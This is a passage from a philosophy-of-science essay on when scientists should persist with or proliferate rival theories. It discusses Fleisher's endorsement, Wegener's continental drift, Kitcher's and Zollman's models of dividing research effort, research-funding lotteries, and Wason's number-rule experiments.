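Šešelja and Christian Straßer suggest what such reasons might be in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit* (2014). A young theory should not be judged as if it were finished, but it may already have a strength that its rivals lack. It is worth working on if it explains something important, especially something the leading theory cannot explain, and if it connects with established knowledge in other fields. It also needs a plan for dealing with its main problems, much like Lakatos's positive heuristic. After that, the theory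 has to explain more or its plan has to improve.

These tests are easier for a young theory to pass than Lakatos's, because they don't require it to predict new facts. They are also vaguer, because Šešelja and Straßer deliberately leave open what counts as an important explanation. Scientists with different standards may therefore disagree about whether a theory passes. Duerr and Fischer, in *Rationally warranted promise*, list several other proposals and ask on what basis anyone should choose between them.

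Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, add that whether pursuit is rational depends on who pursues what, and for which goals. A field may need someone to work on a theory even though no particular scientist has a duty to do so.

### Defending a theory without believing it

In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is poisonous, and Ellie thinks they are probably right. But few people are working on another idea, that the moths use their colours to signal to one another, so she takes it up. She collects evidence for it, defends it in print and sticks to it when her colleagues disagree, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

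Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement and thinks it is rational because it helps research. Contrary results sometimes turn out to be misleading, so it is useful to have people who keep developing the best version of a theory. Ellie also has reason to endorse the signalling idea because few others are working on it, though that would be a bad reason to believe it and is, if anything, a reason to doubt it.

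Ellie may endorse an unlikely theory but not one she knows to be false. Her reasons for endorsing it must also concern the research itself. Fleisher does not count a good sandwich shop near the signalling laboratory as the right kind of reason, even if it might help her think more clearly. When she places a bet or advises a government, she should go by what she believes rather than what she endorses.

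On this account, Ellie can persist without ignoring any evidence. Suppose she gives the signalling idea a probability of 30 per cent, and a disappointing experiment lowers it to 15. She should admit the drop, but she can still plan the next experiment if she expects to learn something from it.

Elizabeth Jackson has objected that endorsing a theory without believing it is a "spineless" sort of commitment. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, illustrates the objection with a philosopher who defends a theory in a conference talk and then, over drinks, admits to being only about 40 per cent confident in it. Jackson thinks that people should be willing to defend their deepest convictions everywhere, not only at work. Fleisher replies that belief is a less reliable source of commitment than it looks. Scientists who believe a theory and then receive strong evidence against it must either give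 up the belief or hold it irrationally, whereas those who endorse the theory can rationally stay committed to it.

Fleisher's example of courageous endorsement is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work on stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed excess acid, often due to stress, and had largely abandoned the idea of a bacterial cause in the 1950s. Marshall and Warren took the idea up again, and Marshall drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they cause disease. They later won a Nobel Prize. The example shows that it can be right to pursue an unpopular theory, but it is an odd one to use against Jackson, because Marshall probably believed the theory if he was willing to drink the broth.

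It may also be hard in practice to spend decades on a theory one thinks is probably false. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in *Grit* (2019) that people often abandon difficult long-term goals because setbacks make them lose confidence that they will succeed. People with grit resist this loss of confidence, even though the setbacks are real evidence that they may fail. Morton and Paul think this resistance can be rational, though it often isn't, and that whether it is depends partly on the situations a person usually faces. Difficult projects usually involve setbacks even when they succeed, so a person who took each one at face value would nearly always stop too early.

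This defence of grit seems to depend on permissivism, the disputed view that the same evidence can justify more than one degree of confidence. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to any claim. If uniqueness is correct, a hopeful scientist and a discouraged one with the same evidence cannot both be reasonable in what they expect. Fleisher's account of endorsement avoids the dispute, because two scientists can be equally doubtful about a theory and still have different reasons to work on it.

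Fleisher could also answer that Ellie only needs to be confident that the work is worth doing, because she will learn something about moths even if they don't signal. That is plausible for a few years of experiments. It would be less comforting to someone who had spent a whole career on a failed theory, and many people may not start such a career unless they believe in the theory.

### What to do with unwelcome evidence

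The American philosopher Saul Kripke presented a danger of belief as a paradox in a 1972 lecture. Suppose someone knows that a claim is true. Any evidence against it must then be misleading, because it points away from the truth. People should ignore evidence they know is misleading. It seems to follow that anyone who knows something may ignore all evidence against it.

Gilbert Harman's 1973 reply, which became the standard one, is that new evidence can make people lose knowledge they had. A traveller who has read the timetable may know that a train leaves at nine, and then see a notice that it leaves at ten. Even if the notice is a mistake, the traveller no longer knows when the train leaves, and so cannot use that knowledge to dismiss the notice. But a traveller who never looks at the notice keeps the knowledge, so Harman's reply deals less well with people who avoid the evidence altogether,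 as Peirce's friend begged him to do with a certain newspaper.

People may still have better reasons to resist evidence than those Kripke's argument gives them. Jakob Donskov's thesis on how firmly people should hold their beliefs explains rational resistance by the evidence they have and gives knowledge no special role. Schindler similarly argues that a paradigm's successes justify normal scientists' commitment to it.

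A scientist pursuing a troubled theory does not know that it is true, so they cannot use Kripke's argument, which requires that knowledge. The argument is more tempting to people who are sure of an established theory and hear about a rival.

Most scientists consider unwelcome evidence, but they may examine it much harder than evidence they like. In a 1979 experiment, American psychologists gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Both groups said afterwards that they were more convinced of their original view. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argues that this response is more reasonable than it sounds. If people look hard for another explanation of an unwelcome result and find a good one, the result counts for less. Scientists do the same when they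 spend more time on an anomaly than on a measurement that came out as expected.

People who check unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence should allow for the difference. Suppose someone reads ten studies that support their view and ten that go against it, and half of all such studies contain a serious flaw. They check only the unwelcome ones, find five flawed, and conclude that the evidence favours their view by ten studies to five. They are right to discount the five flawed studies, but they should also expect about five of the welcome ones to be flawed, which would leave the two sides even.

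The philosopher Heather Battaly distinguishes closed-mindedness from perseverance. In *Closed-Mindedness and Dogmatism* (2018), she describes closed-minded people as unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant alternatives. They are dogmatic if the alternatives they refuse to consider conflict with something they already believe. Perseverance means continuing toward an intellectual goal despite obstacles, and a scientist can persevere while taking every serious objection into account. But Battaly's definition of closed-mindedness depends on which alternatives are relevant, and people on opposite sides of a dispute are likely to disagree about that.

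### Promise and past spending

Scientists may also stay with a theory because they have already put time or money into it. Economists call unrecoverable time or money a sunk cost, and it is a mistake to count it as a reason to continue. Suppose a chemist has spent nine years on one method. Another year's work has a 10 per cent chance of success with that method and a 30 per cent chance with a new one, and success would be worth the same with either. The chemist should switch, because neither choice can recover the nine years.

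Feyerabend's principle of tenacity avoids this mistake, since scientists who follow it choose the most promising theory, and promise is about the future. *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who similarly thought that a programme's promise of future innovation does more to justify working on it than its track record does.

Past work can still matter indirectly. Nine years of work may have given the chemist skills and equipment that improve the old method's chances, and a record of successful predictions is some evidence that more will follow. Fleisher writes that researchers should not drop a "costly research program" as soon as strong contrary evidence appears. The expense is a good reason to continue only if someone would have to incur it again to restart the program should the evidence turn out to be misleading.

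Scientists can find it hard to tell which kind of reason keeps them working on a theory. They could ask whether a newcomer with the same skills and equipment, who had spent nothing on the theory, would choose to work on it now.

### Wegener and continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and then drifted apart. At the time, some geologists believed that the continents and oceans had always been where they are now. Others believed that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that land that had once joined the continents had collapsed into the sea.

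Šešelja and Erik Weber applied the tests of pursuit-worthiness to this case. Wegener's theory could explain why both sides of the Atlantic have similar fossils, and similar kinds of earthworms and snails, which could hardly have crossed an ocean. It could also explain why rock layers match on the two coasts and why some places that are now warm show signs of ancient ice. Geologists who thought the continents had never moved had to call these similarities accidental. Those who believed in sunken land had to explain how it could sink, because continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath the oceans.

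The theory's worst problem was that nobody knew what could move a continent. Wegener suggested two forces, one from the Earth's rotation and one from the tides, but they were nearly a million times too weak. He did have the beginnings of a plan, because many geologists already thought that the Earth's crust floats on material that flows very slowly. Continents could therefore in principle move sideways, and others could investigate that material. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity drives currents in it that carry the continents along. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had already gone to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those at home. He found them so similar that he thought the two continents had once been no more than 800 kilometres apart.

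Šešelja and Weber conclude that continental drift was worth pursuing throughout the 1920s and 1930s, but that it was also reasonable not to accept it yet. They knew that drift would be accepted in the 1960s, which may have made its early plans look more promising to them. They did not apply the tests to the two rival theories, which they think may also have been worth pursuing.

Wegener seems to have believed his theory more firmly than the evidence allowed. Many American geologists objected that he presented it as fundamentally correct instead of as a hypothesis to test. Most of his supporters were more cautious. Holmes, who did the most in those years to solve the theory's main problem, was not fully convinced of it and called his own version "a working hypothesis of unusual promise". His case is better evidence than Marshall's broth that scientists can do valuable work on a theory without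 believing it. But Wegener, who did believe it, kept revising his book on drift through four editions between 1915 and 1929.

Critics also accused Wegener of dogmatism. Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (quoted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*). Lake also thought him blind to every fact against the theory. The second charge is unfair. Geologists had found what looked like a glacial deposit near Boston, which by Wegener's account had been in the tropics at the time. He answered that something other than ice might have produced it. He and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, also questioned its age, and geologists have since assigned it to a much earlier period. When the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that earthquake waves show that the Earth's interior is rigid, Wegener replied that the same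 material may resist a sudden shock and still flow under slow pressure. He also admitted that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared".

By Battaly's definition, then, Wegener was not closed-minded about the objections. CUNY's *Wegener and the Continental Drift Hypothesis Issues* quotes him as saying that each new discovery "may modify the conclusions we draw", and his replies to critics suggest that he meant it.

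Wegener was less critical of evidence that supported his theory. He thought measurements of Greenland's position might show it moving away from Europe, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error. In 1912 he estimated the speed at about two metres a year, which was at least a hundred times too high. If he had examined these figures as critically as he examined the Boston deposit, he would have claimed less for them.

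Sunk costs cannot explain why Wegener took up continental drift, since he had been reading geology seriously for only about four months when he first presented the theory. He hoped it would simplify the history of the Earth, so his reason concerned what the theory might achieve. His motives in 1929 are harder to judge, because by then he had been defending it for 17 years. But he added new evidence to each new edition of his book, and the work of du Toit and Holmes could have given a newcomer that year good reasons to join him.

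Some of Wegener's opponents do worse on these tests than he does. The American geologist Charles Schuchert acknowledged in 1926 that the matching rocks on the two sides of the Atlantic gave drift its greatest support, yet in 1931 he still spoke of "the Wegener sliding circus". Another American, Bailey Willis, called drift a fairy tale in a 1944 article. Both were entitled to reject the theory, since it still lacked a proven mechanism. But according to the historian Homer Le Grand, whom Šešelja cites, Willis was hostile even to other geologists using it as a working hypothesis. To justify that, he needed to show that nobody could learn anything by working on it.

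## Whether groups learn more when some members hold out

In the 1920s du Toit and Holmes had good reasons to work on continental drift. Geology might have gained from their work even if their reasons had been poor, because a field can benefit from a few people working on an unpopular theory. Since about 1990, philosophers have used mathematical models and computer simulations to find out when this is true.

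Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. At first, the evidence gives the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory 0.49. Then an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the two figures. If every chemist always works on the more probable theory, they all switch within a short time. Each has behaved sensibly, but Kitcher thinks anyone in charge of chemistry would want some of them to switch more slowly.

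Kitcher thinks this problem remains even if we distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it. In his view, someone who works alone and wants true beliefs should pursue the theory they consider more likely, and researchers have a reason to pursue the less likely one only when colleagues are already working on the favourite. This is slightly too strong, since even a lone researcher might start with an unlikely theory that is easy to test, as Peirce advised.

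### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose that ten researchers want to discover the structure of a molecule and can use either of two approaches, A and B. If n people work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). One person on A has a 30 per cent chance of success and two have 45 per cent. Each further person adds half as much as the one before, so A's chance can never exceed 60 per cent. B is half as likely to succeed as A with the same number of people.

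Any researcher working alone should choose A. But if all ten choose it, the last few add almost nothing, and the group's chance of success is about 0.60. Moving four of them to B lowers A's chance only from 0.599 to 0.591, and gives B a chance of 0.281. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.591) × (1 − 0.281) ≈ 0.71

No other division of the ten does better. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed. On that assumption, the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances, which is 0.87 when the ten are divided into six and four.

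Kitcher also wanted to know whether a group could divide itself well with nobody in charge. He imagined researchers who care only about winning a prize, and assumed that everyone working on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. If there is a prize for each approach that succeeds, a researcher's chance of winning is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it:

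| On A | On B | Group's chance of success | Prize chance, each person on A | Prize chance, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.098 | 0.070 |

If everyone starts on A, the first person to switch to B more than doubles their chance of a prize. Others follow until seven people are on A and three are on B. Moving from A to B would then lower a person's chance from 0.085 to 0.070, and moving back to A would lower it from 0.088 to 0.075. The group therefore settles at this division, which is almost as good as the best one. Kitcher shows that when approaches respond quickly to extra people, selfish researchers divide themselves roughly in proportion to each approach's best possible chance, here 0.6 to 0.3. This is close to the division by probability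 that Kuhn had dismissed as absurd.

The three people on B can agree that A is more likely to work and still stay on B in the hope of a prize, so nobody in this example is stubborn. The example supports having some people work on a rival, which is part of proliferation, but it gives nobody a reason for tenacity.

Tenacity matters more when an approach needs many people before it has much chance of working. Kitcher gives a formula for such cases. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers and that each approach needs 30 of them to reach its full chance of success, which is again 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. With everyone on A, each researcher has a 0.006 chance of the prize. Someone who left for B alone would have a chance of only about 0.001, so nobody leaves, although a better division would raise the field's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.72. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory heads who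 can take their staff with them. If ten people left together, each would have a chance of about 0.008. A few stubborn people could have the same effect. If seven of them stayed on B despite having a lower chance of the prize there, an eighth would gain by joining, and others would then follow.

### Choosing between theories

Theories that contradict each other cannot both be true, so Kitcher treats the choice between them separately. Suppose that one of two theories is true and that the first has probability q₁ and the second q₂. If everyone works on the first, the field gains an amount u if that theory is true and loses u if it is false. If the field gives both theories a proper chance, it has a probability p of settling the dispute, which is worth a smaller amount, v. Dividing the field is better if:

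p × v > (q₁ − q₂) × u

For example, if p is 0.8 and v is half of u, the field should divide its efforts whenever the leading theory's probability is below 0.7. Kitcher's chemists easily meet this condition, since their two theories have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

The condition fits Kitcher's historical examples less well. He says that Joseph Priestley did chemistry no harm by continuing to defend phlogiston in the 1790s, and that du Toit helped geology by continuing to work on drift. In both cases most experts thought the leading theory was far ahead. With a gap that large, the best division under the formula puts everyone on the leading theory. The formula also covers only divisions in which both theories have enough people, so Kitcher cannot use it to calculate what one or two holdouts contribute.

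In Kitcher's model, researchers know how likely each approach is to succeed. Michael Strevens made a similar assumption in a 2003 model of how scientists compete to be first with a discovery (Shaw 2018, *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*). Real scientists have to try the approaches to learn which is better, and their early results may mislead them.

### Learning from one another's trials

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of scientists who learn from their own results and those of colleagues, building on earlier work by two economists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains models of this kind with the example of doctors who can prescribe either of two drugs. Each doctor prescribes the drug that seems better so far, counts how many patients recover, sees the counts of some colleagues, and uses Bayes's rule to revise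 their opinion of the drugs. The doctors never prescribe the drug they consider worse just to learn more about it. If an unlucky run of results persuades all of them to stop using the better drug, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Zollman ran this model on a computer with two options whose success rates differed by 0.001. In each round, every simulated scientist, or agent, tried one option 1,000 times. The better option succeeds on average one more time per 1,000 trials, but chance typically changes the count by about 16. The agents would need about two million trials of each option to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

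Zollman compared groups with different lines of communication. Groups agreed soonest when every agent saw everyone's results, but they were also the most likely to settle on the worse option, because a misleading batch of results reached everybody at once. Groups did better when the agents formed a circle and each saw only the results of two neighbours. A few agents then usually kept trying the better option long enough to bring the others back to it.

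Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor, Palmer, examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived there. He had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers accepted his result and stopped looking until Warren and Marshall returned to the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Zollman thought that medicine might have done better if fewer people had read the study, or if some of its readers had been harder to persuade.

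Zollman also tested stubbornness by letting agents start with opinions as firm as if they had seen thousands of trials. This made the fully connected groups much more reliable, because one bad batch of results no longer changed everyone's mind. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a group needs its members to disagree for a while but not indefinitely.

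This is an argument for a limited form of tenacity. It assumes that the agents' choices affect which facts they can learn, which resembles Feyerabend's argument against the autonomy principle. But Zollman's agents understand every result immediately, unlike the physicists in Feyerabend's example of Brownian motion, and they need holdouts only to produce results that nobody else is collecting.

### How hard the problem has to be

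Zollman had claimed that less communication makes groups more reliable however much the options differ. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by running the same kind of simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. They kept one option's success rate at 0.5 and varied the other's from 0.501 to 0.7. Their groups had 4 to 100 agents, who made 1 to 6,000 trials per round.

For ten agents making 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage over the fully connected group was less than 2 percentage points when the better option had a success rate of 0.51, and zero when that rate was 0.525 or higher. Larger groups gained little from the circle even with Zollman's original rates. With 100 agents, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12 per cent of the time and the circle 100 per cent, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree and the fully connected group only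 20. The circle was never less accurate in the end, but on easy problems it took longer without being more accurate.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, either because the options are very similar or because the group has little data. If the options are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm. A more important case is when the options differ more but trials are rare, as they may be when each experiment takes years. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit grows when agents make fewer trials per round, though they say they do not know which settings describe real scientific communities.

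They also say it would be odd to withhold data from scientists because data are scarce. They would rather let everyone see all the results and have some scientists be stubborn or explore options that look worse. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld had already studied agents who sometimes try the option they consider worse. In a follow-up, Rosenstock and colleagues compared groups of eight such agents, connected either in a circle or all to one another. The circle did better when the agents explored 5 per cent of the time, and the fully connected group did better at 35 per cent. Both differences shrank as the better option's advantage grew.

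Fleisher's entomologist, Ellie, behaves like one of these exploring agents because she works on a theory she thinks is probably false. A field with enough people like her could get the benefit of holdouts without anyone ignoring evidence or believing anything more firmly than the evidence allows.

### Confirmation bias

People often hold opinions more firmly than they should. Confirmation bias is the tendency to trust evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that does not. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added this bias to a model much like Zollman's, with the same difference of 0.001 and the same 1,000 trials per round. Every agent sees everyone's results but may ignore them.

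Let λ be the probability an agent assigns to a colleague's result, given what the agent already believes. The agent accepts the result with probability λᵗ, where t measures the strength of the bias. If t is 0, agents accept every result. If λ is 0.1, an agent accepts the result 56 per cent of the time when t is 0.25, and 18 per cent of the time when t is 0.75.

Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each setting, with t between 0 and 0.75. With a stronger bias, groups settled on the better option more often but took longer to agree. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds, but with t at 0.75 a few had still not agreed after 30,000. The bias helped even though it was equally strong in agents who favoured the worse option, because it kept both options in use for longer.

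Some of this benefit may have little to do with bias. λ is the probability of one exact count of successes out of 1,001 possible counts, so it is small even for a result the agent expected. For an option that succeeds about half the time, λ is at most about 0.025. With t at 0.25, an agent would reject even the most likely result about 60 per cent of the time. These agents hear much less from one another than they seem to, and Zollman had already shown that hearing less can help.

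*Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, the earlier paper on which the 2026 chapter is based, also considers a stronger bias, in which agents always reject unlikely results instead of occasionally accepting them. Some groups then split permanently, with one side never accepting the evidence that would have changed its mind. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk used a different learning rule in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making* and also found that groups can benefit from the bias. Gabriel and O'Connor admit that whether any of this happens in real groups is a separate question.

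### Searching for untried approaches

In all the models so far, both options exist from the start. They can show that a field gains when somebody keeps working on a neglected option, but not that anyone should invent a new one. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon came closer to showing that in 2009. Their *Division of Cognitive Labor* compares a research topic to a landscape whose shape scientists do not know in advance. Each point is a way of studying the topic, and its height represents how significant the results would be.

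Weisberg and Muldoon placed agents at random on low ground and gave them rules for moving. Some agents ignored the others and just tried to climb. Followers looked for neighbouring points somebody had already tried and moved to a higher one. Mavericks preferred neighbouring points nobody had tried. Groups of followers did worse than agents who ignored one another, while groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also helped the followers find more.

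This is the clearest support for proliferation among these models, but several of its assumptions favour the mavericks. Exploring takes no more effort than copying, whereas developing a new theory may take years. Shaw also reports criticisms by other philosophers. Johanna Thoma objected that agents can move only to neighbouring points, although real scientists can take up a very different approach. J. McKenzie Alexander and two colleagues thought that Weisberg and Muldoon had considered too few kinds of agents. The benefit of dividing the work may also be smaller when approaches can differ in more than two ways. And Weisberg and Muldoon describe all their agents as doing normal science, so even the mavericks never contradict the accepted theory, which Feyerabend wanted scientists to do.

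### Data that would test the models

Kitcher's example and the mavericks support a modest form of proliferation, in which some people work on approaches that others neglect. Zollman's stubborn agents and Gabriel and O'Connor's biased ones support tenacity, as long as enough contrary evidence eventually changes their minds. To find out whether real fields work this way, historians and funding bodies would need records of failures as well as successes.

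Researchers could test Kitcher's model by looking at problems that several groups tackled with different methods, and counting how many people used each method and how long it took to succeed or fail. If he is right, the first few people to work on a neglected method should usually improve a field's chances of solving the problem more than the same number added to a crowded one. But if a method needs a critical mass, the first few should make almost no difference.

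To test Zollman's model, researchers could compare fields where results spread quickly with fields where they spread slowly. Researchers in well-connected fields should agree sooner and reverse themselves more often, but only on problems where data are scarce or the options are very similar. Experiments with people would test the model more directly, because the experimenter can control who sees whose results.

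Evaluating the claim that stubbornness helps requires knowing how often scientists who held out against their field turned out to be right. Du Toit was right and Priestley was wrong, but two cases are too few to estimate the proportion. It would also matter whether the holdouts kept producing results that others could use. In these simulations, an agent who prefers an unpopular option keeps testing it and reports every result, which a stubborn scientist may not do.

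### Distributing money by lottery

Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor argued in 2023 that many of the ways these models keep opinions diverse would be impractical or unethical in real science. In some models, for example, a little mistrust between groups improves learning, but it would be wrong to teach scientists to mistrust one another. They preferred to have funding bodies coordinate research topics, to require companies to share their research, and to promote the work of scholars their fields tend to ignore. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, also thinks that whether a community divides its work well depends partly on its institutions, and not only on an invisible hand such as competition for prizes.

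A funding body that tried to use Kitcher's model would have to know how likely each approach is to succeed. Shaw uses Feyerabend's arguments against the assumption that people can predict the content of future research, which Shaw calls the projection postulate. Scientists have often revived abandoned ideas, so a theory that looks worthless now may be valuable in fifty years. Research can also have uses that nobody had in mind. In 1910 a funder would have seen work on the radiation from hot bodies as a contribution to quantum physics, but climate science now depends on it too.

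Shaw thinks peer reviewers, the scientists whom funders usually ask to judge proposals, favour familiar ideas. He cites an analysis of 32,546 funding applications to the US National Institutes of Health, in which a proposal's novelty made a difference of only 1.4 points to its score, compared with 6.7 for its significance. He accepts that experts can make reasonable predictions within an established programme, where they agree on what a good result would be.

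Shaw therefore proposes two ways of giving out money. His version of proliferation is a lottery for new ideas, in which reviewers would remove only the proposals from cranks and the rest would have equal chances. His version of tenacity is separate funding for established programmes, either as long-term grants or as many smaller ones that reviewers judge in the usual way. He limits this tenacity with an idea from Peirce, who thought that a science's discoveries become more expensive and less valuable as it ages. For example, the chemist William Wollaston had made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while later chemists with elaborate equipment found less of interest. Shaw thinks funders should give a programme money more slowly once its returns start to fall, but they need not end it.

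With the separate funds, Shaw answers Shahar Avin's objection that hardly any project would win lotteries often enough to continue. If one proposal in five wins each draw, the chance of winning three times in a row is less than 1 per cent. But Shaw's answer protects the wrong theories, because he wants long-term grants to build on well-established theoretical work. A promising theory in serious difficulty, like continental drift in 1925, would have to rely on luck in each draw.

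Barbara Goodwin objected to lotteries in which reviewers first sort proposals into good, doubtful and bad. She argued that reviewers will misplace some proposals near each boundary, and that moving the boundary only creates new doubtful cases, until every proposal has to enter the draw. Shaw replies that his scheme has only one boundary and that few proposals lie close to it. This may be too optimistic, since a few reviewers as hostile to continental drift as Bailey Willis could have removed proposals on it before the draw.

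Critics also doubt that experts predict as badly as Shaw believes. *Fund people, not projects IV*, a post on the blog Nintil, reviewed the evidence and found that peer review predicts the later impact of research substantially better than chance, though far from perfectly. If so, a lottery would give some money to worse projects. But Avin's *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) argues that the effects of research change over time, and that a random element can counteract reviewers' preference for what is familiar now. A lottery might also save some work. Shaw cites an estimate that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing applications for a single round of medical grants in 2012.

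A few funding bodies already use random selection to encourage unusual ideas. According to *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), the Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing so in 2013 and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany in 2017. Roumbanis asks whether a lottery could fully replace peer review or must always include some check on quality. In later work, Shaw argues that lotteries will not make funding fair to groups that have received less of it, and that funders should combine lotteries with affirmative action.

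A funder could test Shaw's proposal by randomly assigning acceptable applications to either a lottery or ordinary review and comparing the results. The comparison might take decades if, as Shaw argues, the value of a new idea often becomes clear only long after it has been funded.

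## What experiments and historical surveys show about working with rivals

The agents in a computer model treat rival options as programmed. To find out what people do, psychologists have given volunteers small discovery problems and watched them form and test hypotheses. Other researchers have studied the records of real science, comparing past episodes with what philosophers say about them or counting who published what.

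### A rule about three numbers

In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced the rule when they felt sure of it, and nearly 80 per cent got it wrong the first time. A typical student might guess "even numbers that go up in twos", propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear that both sets fitted. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that fits the student's guess also fits this rule, so testing only such sets could never show that the guess was wrong. Proposing 1, 7, 23 would have exposed the mistake, because that set fits Wason's rule but not the student's guess.

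Wason thought the students were trying to confirm their guesses when, as Popper advised, they should have been trying to refute them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that most later studies agreed with him, but disputes this interpretation. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha gave a good reason to doubt it. Testing a case that your hypothesis says should fit is often the quickest way to find out that you are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 minerals are magnetic, and a geologist's hypothesis picks out 100 as magnetic, of which only 50 are. Testing one of these 100 contradicts the hypothesis half the time. Testing one of the other 900 contradicts it only about 6 per cent of the time, because only 50 of them are magnetic. The same habit fails in Wason's task because his rule is much broader than people's guesses.

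### An artificial universe

For *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment*, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1977) wanted a problem more like real research. Their volunteers watched a particle move among shapes on a computer screen and formed hypotheses about the laws that governed it. They were then shown pairs of screens and chose one from each pair. On one screen they could make observations that would probably confirm their hypothesis, and on the other they could test alternatives. They strongly preferred the first kind, and instructing them to look for refutations made no difference. But volunteers who found a result that plainly contradicted their hypothesis rejected the hypothesis.

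These people responded sensibly to contrary evidence but rarely looked for it, which is roughly what Feyerabend feared would happen in a field without rival theories. The experiment doesn't support his stronger claim about Brownian motion, because anyone who chose the other screen could have understood what they saw there without first working out a new theory.

In 1978 the same three psychologists reported on a much more complicated universe, which 16 students explored for about ten hours each. They taught half the students to compare several hypotheses and look for results that would rule some out, a method the physicist John Platt had called "strong inference". The lessons had little effect. This time the students often kept a hypothesis after a result contradicted it, or dropped it and came back to it later.

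The experimenters came to think that keeping a hypothesis after a contrary result was not always a mistake. A first hypothesis about a complicated system is nearly always partly wrong. Someone who drops it at the first contrary result also loses the part that was right, and may never have an idea definite enough to be worth testing. It may work best to look for confirmation early and for refutation later, once the hypothesis has been developed. Tweney later argued that Michael Faraday had worked this way in 1831, when he discovered that a changing magnetic field can produce an electric current. Faraday set aside many failed experiments at first, and looked hard for other explanations once he had an effect he could reproduce.

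This is close to Feyerabend's simplest reason for tenacity, that theories improve only if somebody keeps working on them. It also suggests a limit he did not set, since a scientist who follows the advice has to become more critical as the theory matures. But the evidence comes from only 16 students and one exceptional physicist. Tweney and six colleagues tested the idea more directly in 1980, using Wason's number task. They introduced participants to the possibility of refutation only after the participants had built up a strong hypothesis from confirming results, and these participants found the rule no more efficiently than others did. The number task may have been a poor test of the benefit, because someone whose guess fails can make another in a few seconds.

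### DAX and MED

Tweney's group reported three other experiments in the same paper. In one, they told people to try to refute their guesses. People did, but it didn't help them find the rule. In another, people who were taught to consider several hypotheses at once did worse than those who weren't.

The last experiment succeeded. The experimenters told people that every set of three numbers was either a DAX or a MED, that each had its own rule, and that 2, 4, 6 was a DAX. The DAX rule was Wason's rule, and any set that did not fit it was a MED. Hearing that a set is a MED therefore gives people the same information as hearing that it does not fit the rule. Yet in experiments of this kind more than 60 per cent of people find the rule, compared with about 20 per cent when they look for a single rule.

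The MED rule is not a rival to the DAX rule, so this result is not a success for proliferation. Both rules are true, and each describes the sets that the other leaves out. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses, which is closer to what Feyerabend recommended, made them less efficient. In 2006 Maggie Gale and Linden Ball found that people who tried at least one descending set, such as 6, 4, 2, were much more likely to succeed. A clear example of something the rule excludes seems to be what helps. A rival theory can sometimes lead people to such an example, but so can a change in the wording of the question.

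### Several hypotheses in one head or in several

Mynatt, Doherty and another colleague later argued that people can keep only one hypothesis in mind when they decide which evidence to look at. Kuhn seemed to believe something similar about scientists and theories. If so, a field might still benefit from rival theories, as long as different people work on them.

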